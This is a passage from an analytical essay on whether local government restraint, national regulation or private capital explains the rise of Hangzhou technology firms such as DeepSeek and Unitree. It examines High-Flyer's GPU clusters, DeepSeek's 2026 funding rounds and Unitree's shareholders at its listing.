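But this contrast is more about which companies the two governments favoured than how much they interfered. The essay describes both cities as models of "local state-led industrial development", so it is an awkward source for the claim that Hangzhou left firms alone. Hangzhou also favoured a large company, Alibaba. In a 2015 remark that Qian quotes, its founder Jack Ma said that the company was nothing in the eyes of Beijing and Shanghai but became the "local only child" in Hangzhou. Shenzhen, meanwhile, has been a better place for new industries than the essay implies. Zhang Sanbao and colleagues rank its market environment first in the country, and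 Lu cites its drone industry, which built on lightweight materials developed for products such as badminton rackets and fishing rods.

### What the city could not control

National regulators could still intervene when Hangzhou left firms alone, as they did with Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Group. Ant, a payments and lending company in Hangzhou, was preparing what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. In October 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives, and on 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the national market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. The same month, financial regulators ordered Ant to restructure its business.

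The authorities had grounds for concern beyond the speech. Ant arranged huge volumes of loans while putting up little of its own money, and exclusive deals like Alibaba's would concern competition authorities in many countries. Even so, regulators were deciding how two of Hangzhou's most important companies could make money, and the city did not protect its "only child".

This disproves the broad version of the claim, in which Hangzhou's firms did well because the Chinese state left them alone. Lu and Qian's narrower version concerns local officials and is compatible with the crackdown, although neither of their articles discusses the crackdown. National intervention against the city's largest technology company evidently did not stop the six firms. Five were already operating at the time, and Liang started DeepSeek two years later.

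Game Science depended on Beijing in a more routine way. City officials could help with its paperwork, but the national press regulator decides which games can be sold in China. It approved no new games between late July 2021 and April 2022, while *Black Myth* was in development.

### Restraint after the firms became famous

Hangzhou had targeted the humanoid robot industry before the six firms became famous. Its plan for 2024 to 2029, *杭州市人形机器人产业发展规划（2024—2029年）*, names Unitree first among the city's leading companies and describes its H1 humanoid as an existing product, so in this case the city followed the company into the field. That fits the light-touch account, but the plan still committed officials to a particular industry.

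Hangzhou has since added to that commitment with a regulation on "embodied" robots, whose AI perceives and acts through a physical body. It took effect on 1 May 2026 and is the first of its kind in a Chinese city. *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026) reports that lawmakers finished it in less than a year, visited Unitree and other makers, and revised clauses to suit business needs. The official note on the draft gives national strategy and companies' growing calls for support as the two reasons for legislating. Officials were therefore both responding to companies' requests and carrying out industrial policy.

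The 2025 draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, directed the city government to include the embodied AI robotics industry in its development plan and gave departments duties over computing, data, testing sites and land. It also supported public purchases of robots for their first real-world uses. *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025) confirms that the adopted law encourages such purchases.

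Parts of the draft allow for the unpredictability Lu describes. Several projects with clearly different technical approaches could win approval at the same time, and later funding would depend on how they performed against one another. Officials could also grant an "observation period" in which they would rely first on advice and warnings. The adopted law has "sandbox" supervision, which lets companies test new technology under flexible rules. With these provisions, officials don't have to pick the best kind of robot, but they have still picked robotics as an industry to support. Tong and Shen approvingly describe the law as marking out tracks for the industry.

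Other cities have similar laws. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted AI promotion regulations in 2022, and Shanghai's lists market leadership among its principles. Hangzhou's regulation on connected vehicles took effect in May 2024, so the city was already planning industries before the Six Little Dragons became famous, though their fame probably made its planning for robots more ambitious.

Enforcement seems to have stayed light. Wu Huanqing and Zhang Xuan's *杭州："一人公司"风乍起* (2026) describes how the city treats one-person companies that use AI to do most of the work. Founders can register at a single desk, and for one to three years officials mainly offer guidance and risk warnings to companies in a trial scheme. But the city also wants more than 5,000 fast-growing companies of this type by 2028, according to Zhejiang Daily's *杭州在推动创新发展上一浪接一浪* (2026). The same article reports that companies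 will lead or join more than 90% of the city's major research projects in 2026, which should give them considerable influence over what researchers work on.

The city is also promoting a new group of companies, the "New Eight Steeds". Local media gave the name to eight start-ups that took part in a discussion at an investment conference in May 2026. Their products include smart glasses, AI chips, satellites and robotic hands. The Hangzhou Investment Promotion Bureau's press release *Meet Hangzhou's New Eight Steeds that will define the next decade* (2026) credits a government committed to "companionship without intervention", then adds in the next sentence that local state-owned funds are "heavily supporting the scene". According to Zhejiang Daily, the state investor Hangzhou Capital has backed seven of the eight companies, and another state investor, Hangzhou Jintou, has backed five.

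This is close to what Lu praised, a city that invests early and then stays out of the way, and the slogan may be accurate. But a state fund that owns shares has more reason to care what a company makes next than an official who processes its patent application, because the fund's money is at stake. Neither the bureau nor the newspaper gives the investment terms needed to check the slogan, such as whether the state funds have board seats or vetoes and whether companies must build factories in Hangzhou in return.

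## Private money, from High-Flyer to the stock market

DeepSeek took no money from outside investors until June 2026, seventeen months after it released R1. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that all its earlier funding came from High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. That makes DeepSeek the best case for the private-money explanation.

### A hedge fund with its own supercomputers

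High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the predictions of computer models. Yu dates its founding to 2015, although CGTN (2025) gives 2016. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan. Most of that was probably clients' money, on which hedge funds normally earn fees and a share of any profits. High-Flyer sold its funds directly to clients, and Liang told Yu that cutting out the middlemen left more profit on the same amount of business.

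According to Liang, the fund went from owning about 100 GPUs (the processors used to train AI models) in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, built in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan.

An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, explain how the engineers kept the cost of the second machine down. Nvidia's A100 servers join eight GPUs with very fast links. High-Flyer instead bought a version of the chip that plugs into standard PCIe slots, and put eight in each of about 1,250 servers. Each chip did basic calculations at about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's design, but the cluster cost about half as much, a saving of roughly 40% for the same amount of computing. The chips communicated more slowly, so the engineers wrote software that combined the GPUs' results on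 the servers' main processors while the GPUs kept working. These are the builders' own figures, and the saving would probably be smaller for tasks that need constant communication between chips.

High-Flyer did not design Firefly II mainly for large language models. An and colleagues write that many popular models at the time had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needed little memory. The engineers added faster links between the chips only when language models took off. Liang said that trading alone would have needed just a few GPUs, and that curiosity about AI was the main reason for buying so many. One of his business partners recalled hearing about the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster: "We didn't take him seriously" (Financial Times, quoted in Fortune, 2025).

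The timing mattered because the United States began restricting exports of such chips to China in 2022, so a rival that raised a billion yuan in 2023 could not simply have bought the same machine. Yu cites a Chinese business magazine's estimate that by 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023, lent the new organisation some of its staff, and set up the DeepSeek company that July. Liang described High-Flyer as "one of our funders" and was talking to other potential funders, but found that venture capital firms wanted products soon and a way to sell their shares. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that there were no short-term plans to raise funds and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

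### The case for private backers

Liang comes closest to making the full private-money argument. Basic research earns a poor return, so a company that puts research first needs a backer who doesn't demand a product within a few years. High-Flyer could be that backer because it had its own income and Liang ran both it and DeepSeek. Yu stresses that High-Flyer had the computing power to train a model like ChatGPT before some much larger companies had it.

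The 2024 interview gives the example of DeepSeek's V2 model, which used a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, that needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. The design began as a young researcher's own idea, and a team spent months getting it to work. A start-up with a year's cash left might well have copied an existing design instead.

The business writer Qin Shuo, whom Qian cites, says instead that firms like DeepSeek succeeded by spotting unmet market needs and responding quickly, without relying on state institutes or technology giants. This explanation fits Unitree, which sold relatively cheap robot dogs, better than it fits DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that there was probably no commercial reason for DeepSeek's research.

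Liang said in 2024 that China's innovators lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital. Liang argued that if more investment meant more innovation, the big companies would already have monopolised it. Alibaba and ByteDance were far richer than High-Flyer. High-Flyer's money may have been necessary for DeepSeek, but Liang's choices about how to use it must have mattered too. Lu Ming credits entrepreneurs with this kind of contribution.

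### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the main figures for the first round. Those for the state's share come from The Information, as summarised by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

| Billion yuan | June 2026 | October 2026 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 51 | 105.5 | about 156.5 |
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | none reported | about 20 |
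| Tencent | about 10 | 10 | about 20 |
| CATL (batteries) and affiliates | about 5 | 10 | about 15 |
| State investors | about 1 (2%) | about 28.5 (27%) | about 29.5 (19%) |

The state's 19% overall is 29.5 billion yuan out of 156.5 billion, and nearly all of it arrived in October.

The state's share of the June round was essentially one investment of about 980 million yuan from the national AI fund. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported earlier speculation that China's much larger state chip fund would lead the round, but Liang put in the most. The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan.

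More state investors took part in October, and they were much larger. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of them as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage CITIC Securities each provided about 7.7% of the money, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Together they provided more than half of the state's 27%. China Telecom, China Life and the investment bank CICC also invested, and the national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan.

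DeepSeek raised so much partly because of the price of chips. Zhidongxi reports that the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, and that DeepSeek doubled its target over the same period. The October round was more than a hundred times the cost of Firefly II. High-Flyer's money had been enough to produce R1, but Liang evidently thought later work would need more.

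#### Money without votes

In both rounds, most investors put in money without gaining control of the company. In June, everyone except the national AI fund had to invest through an entity that Liang controlled, give up voting rights and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed on a stock exchange sooner. The national fund presumably holds its shares directly, but 980 million yuan in a company worth 400 billion buys about a quarter of one percent, too little for its votes to matter. Any influence would have to come from special rights in its contract, which DeepSeek has not published, or from the fund's connections in Beijing.

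The second round used a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Company records show 31 new partners in Chengyan, while the share held by a company that Liang controls fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%. The arrangement suggests that Liang's company is the managing partner, which makes the decisions in a limited partnership while the other partners supply the money. If so, it doesn't need a larger share to control Chengyan. 郑 confirms that the new investors have no votes.

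State investors therefore own much less than 19% of DeepSeek, although they provided 19% of the money. If each investor's share of Chengyan is proportional to what it paid, they hold about 27% of Chengyan's 17.265% stake, or 4.7% of DeepSeek, and the national fund's first investment brings this to about 5%.

None of the investors named in these reports is a Hangzhou or Zhejiang government fund. The carmaker Geely is from Hangzhou but is privately owned. A local public fund could be among the smaller partners the press didn't name, though a Hangzhou newspaper site would probably have mentioned it.

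Even a large local investment in 2026 would have come too late to help produce R1. The October round shows that state institutions wanted a stake in DeepSeek once it was worth hundreds of billions of yuan.

### Who owned Unitree when it listed

Unitree relied on outside investors, some of them public. On 19 August 2026, its shares began trading on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*, report that Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan by selling new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company. Its market value at the end of the first day was 342 billion yuan.

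The Standard (2026) lists the main outside shareholders before the sale, which reduced each existing stake by a tenth.

| Shareholder | Stake before the offering |
|---|---|
| Meituan (food delivery) | 9.65% |
| HSG (formerly Sequoia China) | 7.11% |
| MPCi (formerly Matrix Partners China) | 5.45% |
| Beijing Robotics Industry Development Fund | 3.83% |
| China Internet Investment Fund | 2.11% |
| Shareholders classed as directly state-owned | 0.67% |

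Shenzhen Capital Group, an investment company owned mainly by the Shenzhen authorities, holds the 0.67% together with one of its subsidiaries. The label understates state money because Chinese rules generally don't class a limited partnership as a state shareholder, even when a government supplied its capital. The Beijing robotics fund and the China Internet Investment Fund are both limited partnerships.

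These two and smaller funds linked to Shenzhen Capital Group, Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, Shanghai and China Mobile account for about 10% in total. Including two CITIC Securities vehicles would raise that to about 15%. These totals are rough because some of the funds probably also hold private money. The private funds also contain public money. China's national social security fund, for example, supplied 27% of the capital of MPCi's main investment vehicle in Unitree.

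In 2024, the year before the Spring Festival Gala made Unitree famous, the company raised 885 million yuan. At least 275 million of this, nearly a third, came from funds that government bodies backed or managed. The Beijing robotics fund alone invested 150 million, and later nominated one of Unitree's nine directors. Unitree's success was therefore not purely private, although the state-backed money came more than seven years after its founding.

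#### Looking for Hangzhou's money

Hardly any of the identifiable state money came from Hangzhou. Several shareholders have "Hangzhou" in their names, but they include an Alibaba subsidiary, a CITIC fund and private venture funds. Any local public money most likely came through two funds called Rongteng, which are run by a Zhejiang investment manager and together held 2.1%. The prospectus, which lists partners mainly for the largest shareholders, does not name the two funds' investors.

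A Hangzhou investment company for the cultural industries, possibly a public one, had an indirect stake of about 0.01% in Unitree because it supplied 1.3% of the capital of a fund linked to Meituan. By the same calculation, Nanjing's municipal industrial fund had about 0.16% through MPCi. Nanjing, whose failure to produce a company like Unitree had troubled Xinhua Daily, therefore had a larger traceable stake in Unitree than Hangzhou did.

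Nor does the list of shareholders at the offering reveal who was behind Unitree's reported rescue in 2017.

#### Early investors and late ones

Much of the private money also came late. Tencent, Alibaba and Ant Group bought their direct stakes in Unitree in June 2025, after the Gala, at more than three times the price per share that investors had paid the previous August. Some investors were earlier: HSG was a shareholder by the start of 2022, and Meituan held 8% by February 2024. Caixin's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree’s IPO Prospectus Reveals Heavyweight Tech Backers* (2026) notes that DJI, Wang Xingxing's former employer, had missed out.

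Unitree's investors also had the kind of terms that Liang had wanted to avoid. Until September 2025 they held redemption rights tied to a stock market listing, under which they could require the company to buy back their shares. Such rights put pressure on a company to list, but they didn't give Unitree's investors control. Some of Wang's shares carry ten votes each. Including the votes of the employee shareholding vehicle, Wang controlled 69% of the total before the offering and 65% afterwards.

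DeepSeek bought 933,399 shares in Unitree's offering for 140.8 million yuan and agreed to hold them for three years, according to a notice in China Securities Journal (2026). That is about 0.23% of Unitree. DIGITIMES's *What the DeepSeek-Unitree tie-up reveals about China's hard-tech financing* (2026) points out that DeepSeek itself made the purchase, not Liang or a fund associated with him. Investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom each bought 136.2 million yuan of shares in the same offering. DeepSeek's purchase gives two of the six dragons a financial tie, but only from August 2026.

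### How much private money explains

High-Flyer funded only one of the six firms, and the others had more conventional backers. Tencent bought 5% of Game Science in 2021, three years before *Black Myth* came out. Manycore, whose investors included the venture firm IDG Capital, applied in February 2025 to list in Hong Kong. BrainCo and Deep Robotics also raised venture capital.

Hangzhou was not unusually rich in such money either. Qian reports that between 2000 and 2022 venture capital went mainly to Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai. Venture capital in Zhejiang surged in 2024, with 41 new corporate venture funds, but by then firms such as Unitree were already becoming known.

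Provincial investment totals can't rule out private money as a cause of a particular company's success, because a start-up needs only a few investors and they can come from anywhere. HSG's investment in Unitree was just as useful even though Hangzhou's total was modest. But if the decisive investors could have backed a company in any city, they don't explain why these companies were in Hangzhou. High-Flyer is a partial exception, since it was a local firm and DeepSeek grew out of it. Even so, High-Flyer may have been in Hangzhou more because Liang studied at Zhejiang University than because of the city's investors.

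Private money had also become scarce by the time Unitree needed larger sums. According to Qian, yuan-denominated venture funds in China raised $5.4 billion in 2024, down 94% from $88.4 billion in 2022. Dollar funds raised $0.75 billion, down from $17.3 billion. The Beijing robotics fund first invested in Unitree in 2024.
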